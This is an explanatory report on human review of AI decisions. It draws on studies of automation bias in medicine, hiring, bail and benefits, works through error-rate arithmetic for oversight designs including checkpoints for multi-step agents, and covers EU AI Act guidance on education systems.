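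People seem to notice when AI influences their decisions but have little idea whether it makes those decisions better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and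 46%.

These radiologists had just watched the system get everything right, so they had some reason to trust it. The AI was also imaginary, and the researchers chose its errors. A real system's errors may be more obvious, or they may fall on the difficult images that radiologists also get wrong. The experiment shows how far skilled people can follow a machine with a good reputation, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in hospitals.

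There is also good evidence of the opposite problem, where people make too little use of good AI advice. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians with access may have distrusted its answers or not known what to ask. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, also cites an experiment in which radiologists gave too little weight to correct AI predictions.

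### What "45.5% of errors" means

A study of knee scans found both kinds of failure in the same people, which is unusual. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examine 200 patients' MRI scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan once with AI and once without, in random order and with a two-week break in between, for a total of 8,000 pairs of readings.

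In the study, automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 errors (45.5%) that clinicians made when using AI. In these cases, the clinician had been right without the AI but agreed with its wrong answer after seeing it.

This sounds like a reason to get rid of the AI, but it is a large share of a small number. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% when they had the AI, so it removed almost three quarters of their errors. It corrected 833 mistakes and caused 132. Adding up the detailed results gives a fuller picture:

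| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's final answer was right | 90.3% | 6.1% |
| Clinician's final answer was wrong | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings, and the clinicians gave the right answer in two thirds of those. They hardly ever rejected a correct answer from the AI. As a result, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. Even doctors who had not specialised in sports medicine, and who were much less accurate than the AI by themselves, reached 95.5% with its help. That is better than the averages in the 2024 meta-analysis would suggest.

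The experiment made the clinicians' job easier in several ways. They saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis, had looked at examples of its mistakes beforehand, and knew that they shouldn't rely on it completely. All the evidence they needed was on the screen. The AI may not have caused some of the 132 errors, because people who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds anyway. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians had made the same mistake as the AI when working without it, but got the answer right when they saw its wrong diagnosis.

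The clinicians weren't aware of the problem. Of the 20 interviewed afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them, and one said that its mistakes were obvious. Overseers who say they have never had trouble spotting errors may be unaware of the errors they missed.

### Recruiters and lenders

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a reviewer can check a diagnosis against the scan. If a system recommends a white applicant over an equally qualified Black one, that recommendation may not look wrong on its own.

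Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested how biased AI recommendations affect résumé screening, with 528 people and 1,526 rounds of screening. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. The researchers gave the candidates work histories of similar quality and used names and student society memberships to suggest their race. Without AI, or with even-handed recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. They followed the AI whether its bias fitted common American stereotypes or contradicted them.

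The candidates were about equally good, so participants could not have improved their choices much by disagreeing with the AI. Each participant also saw only two rounds with a biased AI, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about what happens when a biased system prefers a clearly worse candidate. But close calls are common in hiring, and a small influence on each one is enough to change who gets interviews. Some participants followed the AI even though they considered its recommendations poor or unimportant.

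The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. These people served as applicants for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well the applicants would do. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" systems used neither.

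Next, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. A third of them had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. They didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Yet this weak influence was enough to change how women fared. Professionals without AI favoured women somewhat. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women.

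Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants were paid according to how well the applicants they chose did, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Their preferences for men or women, or for their compatriots, influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

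That lesson seems right, but the experiment did not really test whether people can catch errors. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at least on the data the researchers had, so someone who cared only about the money had a reason to follow the generic AI. Real employers create a similar conflict. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw it as their job to represent their company's point of view and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

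Wilson's participants followed the AI more closely than the professionals did, perhaps because they had little other information. The professionals could see that one applicant had a better interview score or more education, and many had firm views on what mattered. This suggests that an AI most influences the cases a reviewer finds hardest to decide, where an applicant most needs the reviewer's independent judgement.

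A better system can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI read résumés less closely and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a later study of hiring by Kaya and Bogers (2026), reports that the experienced recruiters in particular did better with the worse AI.

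### Judges who override risk scores

Researchers can plant AI errors in an experiment, but the participants know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers. Court records cover real decisions. However, when a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by using the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a bail case. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic details.

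This weakens the case for letting every judge override the score, but it also shows that some people can improve on an algorithm in real cases. A court could not tell the two groups of judges apart just from how often they disagreed with the score.

People may also override an algorithm because they have a different aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores changed individual sentences, though judges seemed to use them less over time, and there was no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges gave shorter sentences to young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend. Those shorter sentences were a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency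 because young people seem less to blame, and the scores did not measure blame.

An earlier experiment had raised doubts about whether people know when to disagree. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict defendants' risk with the help of a score. The participants did worse than the score alone, and could not judge well how accurate they or the score were. The score also pushed their estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones. The participants were not judges, but the later court study found a similar lack of skill in overriding. Green draws on this kind of evidence to argue against relying on human oversight.

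### What a low override rate can prove

People often cite a low override rate as proof that reviewers only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. The best-known example is from Poland, where job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the digital rights group Panoptykon. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

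The override rate limits how many errors the clerks can have corrected. If the software put 10% of people in the wrong category, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of the results corrected fewer than a tenth of its errors, even if all their changes were right. But if it was wrong about only one person in 200, they could have corrected every error. We can't tell from the override rate alone which was the case. In Poland, the reasons that clerks gave are better evidence of a poor review than the rate.

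The override rate may also miss part of what reviewers do. A clerk who thinks the result is wrong might change the answers they entered until the system gives the category they think is right, which would not count as an override. Or a caseworker might leave the decision alone and tell the claimant how to appeal. A high override rate also doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, as the bail judges show.

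Review times can be more revealing. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the American health insurer used software to flag claims when the treatment wasn't listed for the diagnosis. A doctor then had to sign the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not use AI.

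Nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not review individual patients' records. It also suggests that they could not have caught a refusal that was wrong for a reason outside the two codes the software compared, such as an unusual illness that justified the test. It doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, because the software may well have compared the codes correctly.

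How long a useful review takes depends on the reviewer and the material. The clinicians who caught two thirds of the AI's errors on knee scans spent an average of 9.4 seconds per scan, compared with 14 seconds without AI. They were trained to judge this kind of image, and it was already on the screen. In the same time, a housing officer might not get beyond the first page of a tenant's file. To find out how well either reviewer catches errors, someone has to check a sample of the results they accepted as well as the ones they changed.

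### Loss of skill

Most of these experiments last a few hours or days, but an overseer may work with the same system for years. If she stops practising the task herself, she may become worse at it, and so worse at noticing when the system fails.

The best-known evidence for this comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

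A drop of six percentage points matters a great deal if doctors missed adenomas they would once have found. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so something else may explain the drop. Workload is one possibility, since the centres did 795 of the study's examinations before AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even when doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also less than before it arrived. Loss of skill could not easily explain that, unless the AI was of little help.

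The study therefore supports Bauer's point about the decay of human skills, though it doesn't prove it. It also shows why a test of overseers in their first month may not predict how well they perform in their third year. The effect on oversight depends on which skill they lose. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided could still be good at rejecting the AI's false alarms, because those appear on the screen for her to judge, but she would be less likely to notice an adenoma that the AI had missed, an error of omission.

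### Where human review helped

The strongest recent evidence that human review improves real decisions about people comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works for the company, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

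They divided women's chance of selection by men's. A ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database were equally likely to be selected, and 0.7 means that women were 30% less likely.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, if contacted automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched themselves | 0.81 |
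| Recruiters who used the list, then searched themselves | 0.85 |

The recruiters made the AI's selection less unequal, although the database did not show them candidates' names, photos or gender. Those who used the list and then ran their own searches came closest to parity. The gap also narrowed as recruiters looked more closely, from its widest among candidates they only saw in a list to its narrowest among those they decided to contact.

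The recruiters' review may not have caused all of this. Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ. This is less of a problem for the choices they made from the list itself. When they used the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79.

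A ratio closer to 1 isn't necessarily fairer for every job either. The comparison covers everyone with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified, and more men than women may have the right training for an electrician's job. The study also has no data on whom employers eventually hired.

Even so, the recruiters at Jobindex, unlike the participants in the résumé experiment, could look beyond the AI's suggestions. They typically did, viewing about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacting 23 people. The overseer at the supermarket would be in a much weaker position if the software showed her only the 200 applicants on its shortlist. She could remove an unsuitable applicant, but she would never see a better one ranked 201st.

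## When human review lowers the error rate, and how to design it

A reviewer corrects some of an AI system's wrong answers but also changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. The error rate falls only if she corrects more answers than she makes wrong, which depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on her skill.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to grant or refuse 10,000 claims, and a caseworker reviews every result. Let *e* be the share of the AI's results that are wrong, *d* the chance that she corrects a wrong result, and *f* the chance that she spoils a right one. After the review, the errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she made:

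error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her, the error rate would be *e*. The review therefore lowers it only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Now say she corrects 40% of the wrong results and spoils 3% of the right ones.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 300 |
| Errors she corrects | 400 | 120 |
| Right results she spoils | 270 | 291 |
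| Errors after review | 870 | 471 |

The caseworker is equally good in both columns. With the better AI, she has far fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct results to change wrongly, so she adds 171 errors overall. Her review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the AI is wrong in *f*/(*d* + *f*) of cases, here about 7%.

Reviewers who change even 3% of right results to wrong ones can add many errors, because most results are right. In the knee-scan experiment by Wang and colleagues, clinicians corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors and spoiled only about 0.7% of its right answers. At those rates, review lowers the error rate as long as the AI is wrong more than about 1% of the time. If the clinicians had corrected only 40% of the errors, that threshold would still have been below 2%.

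If reviewers correct many errors, the AI itself may be deficient. Even with review, the worse AI leaves 870 errors, almost three times as many as the better AI makes by itself. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, says that a system that needs frequent intervention is deficient and should not go into use until its developers have dealt with the risks.

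### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that every result is either right or wrong. A claimant's income is a matter of fact, but fairness is harder to determine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. With ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person, and the overseer or her supervisor often has to judge whether that difference is unfair.

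It also assumes that the caseworker performs the same when the AI improves. People become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing on common mistakes in designing oversight. If the caseworker corrects only 25% of the better system's errors, the office ends up with 516 errors instead of 471. Her skill may also fade, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns. The office therefore has to measure *d* and *f* again from time to time, especially after an update.

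No fixed rule for combining people's and AI's predictions works everywhere. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that turn several predictions into one yes-or-no answer. It proves that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as its least accurate predictor only if it essentially always follows the same predictor. Any rule that really combines predictions can therefore do worse than all of its predictors in some setting, so the office needs to know how its own staff and system go wrong.

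### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

With the better AI, the caseworker adds more errors than she corrects if she reviews all 10,000 results. The office could instead give her only the 2,000 that the AI is least certain about. Suppose these contain 210 of the 300 errors, or 70%. She corrects 84 of them and misses 126. She also wrongly changes about 54 of the 1,790 right results. Nobody reviews the other 90 errors, so about 270 remain in total. That is 30 fewer than without review, and 201 fewer than if she reviews everything.

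This works because the AI is wrong in 10.5% of the cases she now reviews, well above the break-even point, and in only about 1% of the rest. In the same total time, she can also spend ten minutes on each case instead of two, because she reviews 2,000 cases instead of 10,000.

The plan's main weakness is that claims that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her. If she corrected fewer than 26% of the errors in this group, or wrongly changed more than 4.7% of the right results, she would again introduce more errors than she corrected.

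*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested selective review on fact-checking. About 1,500 paid American participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. When the AI put the probability at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, but when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it put at 50%.

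From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how accurate different arrangements would be.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested these arrangements on new participants, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Selective review was the most accurate, though only slightly more so than showing people everything, and it needed less human work.

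The advantage of keeping people involved may not last. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public, who could look up little information that a good AI couldn't find itself. A caseworker, by contrast, can telephone a claimant and learn something that isn't in any file.

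In another version of selective review, the AI gives a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the AI decides, and otherwise a person picks from the set. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which restricting people's choice this way made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

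None of this catches errors that the AI makes with a high confidence score, like most of the 90 that nobody sees in the benefits example. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass cases it can't handle to a person, because many systems have no mechanism for this. The office can add fixed triggers, such as sending a caseworker every claim in which the income records conflict with what the claimant declared, whatever the confidence score. It should also have someone check a random sample of the claims that the AI decides alone. In a sample of 400 of those 8,000 claims, four or five errors would be normal, but 20 would mean that the office can no longer rely on the confidence scores.

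Reviewers may prefer this kind of work too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure whether focusing this way caught more errors.

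### When one kind of error is worse

So far, every error has counted the same. But if the office wrongly refuses a claim, someone may lose their home, and if it wrongly grants one, the office loses money that it might recover. The office could therefore have people review refusals only.

Suppose the AI refuses 10,000 claims and is wrong about 3% of them. With the same *d* and *f* as before, the caseworker grants the benefit to 120 people who were entitled to it and 291 who weren't, so errors rise from 300 to 471. The review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.4 times (291/120) as bad as a wrongful award. Many people would probably say it is. The office should decide on this ratio before it sees the results, because a high enough ratio could justify almost any review.

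In cancer screening, the same reasoning supports checking the scans that the AI marks as clear, because a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up. The EDPS suggests telling overseers which kind of error to watch for.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, which help to explain why a reviewer might correct few errors. The most obvious is causal power, the ability to make a real difference. Someone overseeing an AI tool that assesses university applications might have enough of it if she can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. She has none if her stop button doesn't work or her manager always reverses her overrides.

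She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and see how to reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which she may lack if she is exhausted or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She must also have fitting intentions. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks a person of colour highly has power, knowledge and self-control, but his oversight makes the system worse.

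In this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An office therefore can't fairly blame a caseworker for missing an error if it gave her too little information to catch it. Overseers seem to feel this themselves. In a drone-oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

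The conditions are better for finding out what is wrong with a review than for showing that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on the task. An office could conclude that it meets all four conditions and still employ a caseworker who introduces more errors than she corrects. She would actually lack epistemic access, since she doesn't know when to leave the AI's answer alone, but the office would discover this only by checking her decisions.

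### Helping reviewers tell good results from bad

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring to detecting a signal. The overseer collects clues until she has enough evidence to intervene. Telling her to be more suspicious raises both her detection rate, *d*, and her false-alarm rate, *f*, but better clues can raise *d* without raising *f*.

Making the reviewer less suspicious sometimes lowers the error rate. Suppose the office lets her change a result only if she can point to a document that contradicts it, and she now corrects 20% of the AI's errors but makes only 0.5% of its correct results wrong. With the better AI, errors fall from 300 to about 289. She catches half as many errors as before, but her review now slightly reduces the total instead of increasing it.

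Another common proposal is that reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's. Seeing a score first can anchor people, so that they mainly notice evidence that fits it. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about the case first seems to partly reduce this effect, though they then like the system less. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's estimate on uncertain cases lowered predicted accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 when it was hidden on all cases. This suggests that an office could have caseworkers judge uncertain claims on their own before showing them the AI's answer. Doing so takes more time, so it suits decisions that can wait.

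Explanations can make reviewers more accurate or less. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. When the AI's recommendation was wrong but came with a limited, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Other research cited by the EDPS found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to be right. The results probably differ because some explanations help people check the answer and others only make it sound convincing. For example, a caseworker can check "Income too high: €2,400 on the March payslip" against the payslip, but "the claimant's financial profile is stable" doesn't point to anything specific they could check.

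Training seems to work better when it includes the system's actual failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The office should probably also include correct results that look odd, or its staff may learn to distrust everything unusual. It also has to revise the training when the supplier updates the system, because the update may remove old mistakes and introduce new ones.

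Airports train their X-ray screeners while they work. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into images of real bags at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. This gives them a reason to keep looking even though real weapons are rare. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims that contain a known error. The office could also use these planted errors to estimate *d* directly, as long as they resemble real ones. If a caseworker finds 40 of 100, her true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Under the EDPS checklist, such tests must not affect real people, so the office has to make sure that no planted claim results in a payment or a letter.

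The checklist also recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after distressing or high-stakes decisions. The maximum should depend on the task. As the EDPS notes, it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether that person is breaking the law.

### A second reviewer

The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose two caseworkers, each with the original *d* and *f*, independently review all 10,000 results from the better AI.

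| Rule for changing a result | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides alone | 120 | 291 | 471 |
| Either of two can change it | 192 | 573 | 681 |
| Both must agree to change it | 48 | 9 | 261 |

If both caseworkers must agree before a result is changed, they correct fewer errors but spoil almost no correct results, because two people whose mistakes are unrelated rarely make the same one. The office doesn't need to pay for 20,000 reviews, since a second caseworker could look only at the 411 results that the first wants to change and get the same outcome.

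Real reviewers, like the two people who confirm a face match, are less independent than this. The EDPS therefore distinguishes reviews in sequence from reviews in parallel, in which neither person knows what the other decided. Each reviewer may also rely on the other to be careful. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk in a hiring process they documented, which had two official overseers, and concluded that the two needed more clearly defined roles.

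Requiring both caseworkers to agree also makes it harder to stop a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful award, the office might let either caseworker grant a claim but require both to agree before refusing one that the AI would have granted.

### Building in distrust

Most of these measures assume that the office wants its reviewers to find errors. Johann Laux, the legal scholar who wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective* with Baum, has proposed rules for offices that might not. His idea of "institutionalised distrust", described by the EDPS, comes from the argument in democratic theory that citizens can trust a government more if its institutions are built on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux applies this argument to the people who oversee AI.

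He sets out six principles. Under the principle of justification, the office would have to explain in a detailed report why it needs the system and what it expects from it, much as Green proposes. Under periodic mandates, overseers serve for a limited term or rotate, so that they don't become too close to the provider or their own institution. Several people should take part in decisions about oversight, and no body should have a broader mandate than it needs. Claimants must be able to go to court. The office must also be transparent about its oversight, including how the overseers performed in tests and whether they rely on AI themselves.

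These principles mainly protect against bad intentions, which training and better screens do little to change. One drawback is that an overseer who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the system's quirks with her. The principles can also fail if everyone in the organisation shares the same bias, as the EDPS notes. If the whole office thinks most claimants cheat, rotating caseworkers or adding a second one won't help. Courts and published test results are more promising in that case because they involve outsiders.

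### AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent may take 20 steps to handle one claim. It reads the form, requests documents, works out the claimant's income, updates the record, and sends a letter or makes a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight assume a system that gives a person one output to judge. An office that uses an agent also has to decide which steps a person should review.

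If each step is wrong 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about 180 of 1,000 claims will contain at least one wrong step. A caseworker who must approve every step makes 20,000 decisions, only 200 of them about wrong steps. With the original *d* and *f*, she corrects 80 wrong steps and wrongly blocks or changes 594 correct ones. Blocking a correct step often causes only a delay, so these 594 errors may do less harm than it seems. But she will probably soon approve steps without reading them. Requiring approval of every step makes most sense during a trial, or for an agent that takes only a few steps, all of them serious.

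A checkpoint makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose she looks at each claim once, after ten steps, just before the agent does something that is hard to undo. By then almost 10% of claims contain a mistake, which is above her break-even point. But she needs to be able to trace the figures back to the documents. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may miss a payslip that the agent misread at step three.

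*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes, with a person deciding each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. The office might let the agent pay small sums on its own but require a caseworker to approve large payments and every refusal.

Between checkpoints, staff can monitor the agent, but they need a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. A claim from someone who has lived in four countries will look unusual even if the agent handles it correctly, while a refusal caused by a misread date will look like any other refusal. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may not be feasible when several agents work together. The alternative is to look at patterns over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system.

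The office can also check a sample of finished claims. This takes little staff time, but it can easily miss rare errors. If the agent makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 claims and the office checks 100 of the claims at random, there is about a one in three chance that it finds none of the mistakes. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The check also comes after the decision has taken effect, and it does nothing for people outside the sample. Sampling therefore suits steps that the office can reverse, such as a request for another document, while a refusal or an eviction needs human review before it takes effect.

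### What to log

The easiest way to tell whether a review lowers the error rate is to check the overrides. When a decision has only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a claim, every error that the caseworker corrects and every right answer that she spoils is an override. In the example with the better AI, she makes 411 overrides, of which 120 are right and 291 are wrong. Even a random sample of 100 would contain about 29 right overrides and 71 wrong ones. The person who checks the overrides should not know which answer came from the AI.

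The office also needs to check results that she accepted. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 19 errors that she missed.

| What the office records | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Every override, with the AI's result and the final decision | Whether reviewers correct more than they spoil |
| A re-examined sample of accepted results, including both awards and refusals | How many errors remain |
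| Planted errors that reviewers found or missed | How *d* changes over time |
| Disagreements between reviewers | Which cases have no clear answer, or need better guidance |
| Time per case and cases per shift | Whether reviewers could have read the file |
| Successful appeals | Errors that the review missed, but only among people who appealed |
| Changes to the AI system | When to measure everything again |

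Most of these items appear in some form in the EDPS checklist, which gives 10% as an example of the share of logged decisions to sample. It also recommends occasionally testing staff without the AI's help, which would show whether they are losing their skills.

The checklist includes the override rate as a possible performance measure, but the office should not turn it into a target. Caseworkers who have to override 5% of results will do so even if fewer are wrong. Asking them to justify each override can have the opposite effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report whenever they disagree with the system may simply agree with it. The office could instead ask for a short reason in a random selection of cases, whether or not the caseworker changed the result.

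## Education: admissions, grading, placement and exam monitoring

Human review in education often means weighing one judgement against another. An exam essay has no equivalent of the payslips that a benefits office can use to check a claimant's income, and two experienced markers may disagree about whether it deserves 58 or 66. The reviewer is usually a teacher who used to make the judgement alone.

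According to *Education and vocational training*, a page of the European Commission's draft guidance, education is in Annex III of the AI Act because AI systems used there may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems may also discriminate and repeat old patterns of discrimination. The harm can take years to appear. A girl whose school puts her in the lower maths class at 12 may not qualify for an engineering degree at 18, and by then anyone is unlikely to connect the two.

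### The four listed uses

Point 3 of Annex III lists four uses, (a) to (d). The last column of the table covers both systems outside the list and systems the filter exempts.

| Listed use | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions | Evaluating applications; assigning pupils to schools; assessing who can have a scholarship | A chatbot that explains the admission requirements; software that translates applicants' documents |
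| (b) Evaluating learning outcomes | Proposing marks for tests that count towards a final grade | A pronunciation app; a tool that finds ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam questions |
| (c) Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | Placement tests; classifying pupils with special educational needs | Course suggestions for a student's own use; a tool that drafts questions for a teacher's assessment |
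| (d) Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that watches test-takers through the camera, screen and keyboard | Checking homework for plagiarism; checking a test-taker's identity |

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on who uses its output. A platform that recommends degree courses to a school pupil is outside the high-risk list because it informs her own choice, but similar software is high-risk when a university uses it to rank her application. Recommendations can still steer pupils' choices. If the platform has learned that pupils from a poor district rarely study medicine, it may never suggest medicine to a girl who lives there. She could then miss the chance to study it without any university rejecting her, because she never applied.

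Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile with the rest of it. The European Commission says that software which assigns pupils to schools by address, capacity and siblings profiles them, so the filter can never exempt it. Yet the draft accepts that sorting people by simple facts need not be profiling. A town that assigns pupils by a written formula may not be using an AI system at all. Under the draft, a tool that averages a pupil's grades is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, although a plain average hardly counts as AI either.

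The draft also exempts a tool that tracks how each teacher marks over time and flags sudden changes, such as low grades for one group of students who did the same work as others. In recruitment, the Commission treats a comparable tool as high-risk when it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A record of how severely a teacher marks is close to a personal characteristic. If a court treated it as one, a tool that can expose unfair marking would be subject to all the high-risk duties, which might discourage schools from using it.

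The Commission considers placement software high-risk because a wrong classification can limit a pupil's learning for years. Software that places pupils with special needs may use IQ tests, psychologists' reports and medical history, and few teachers are trained to question all three.
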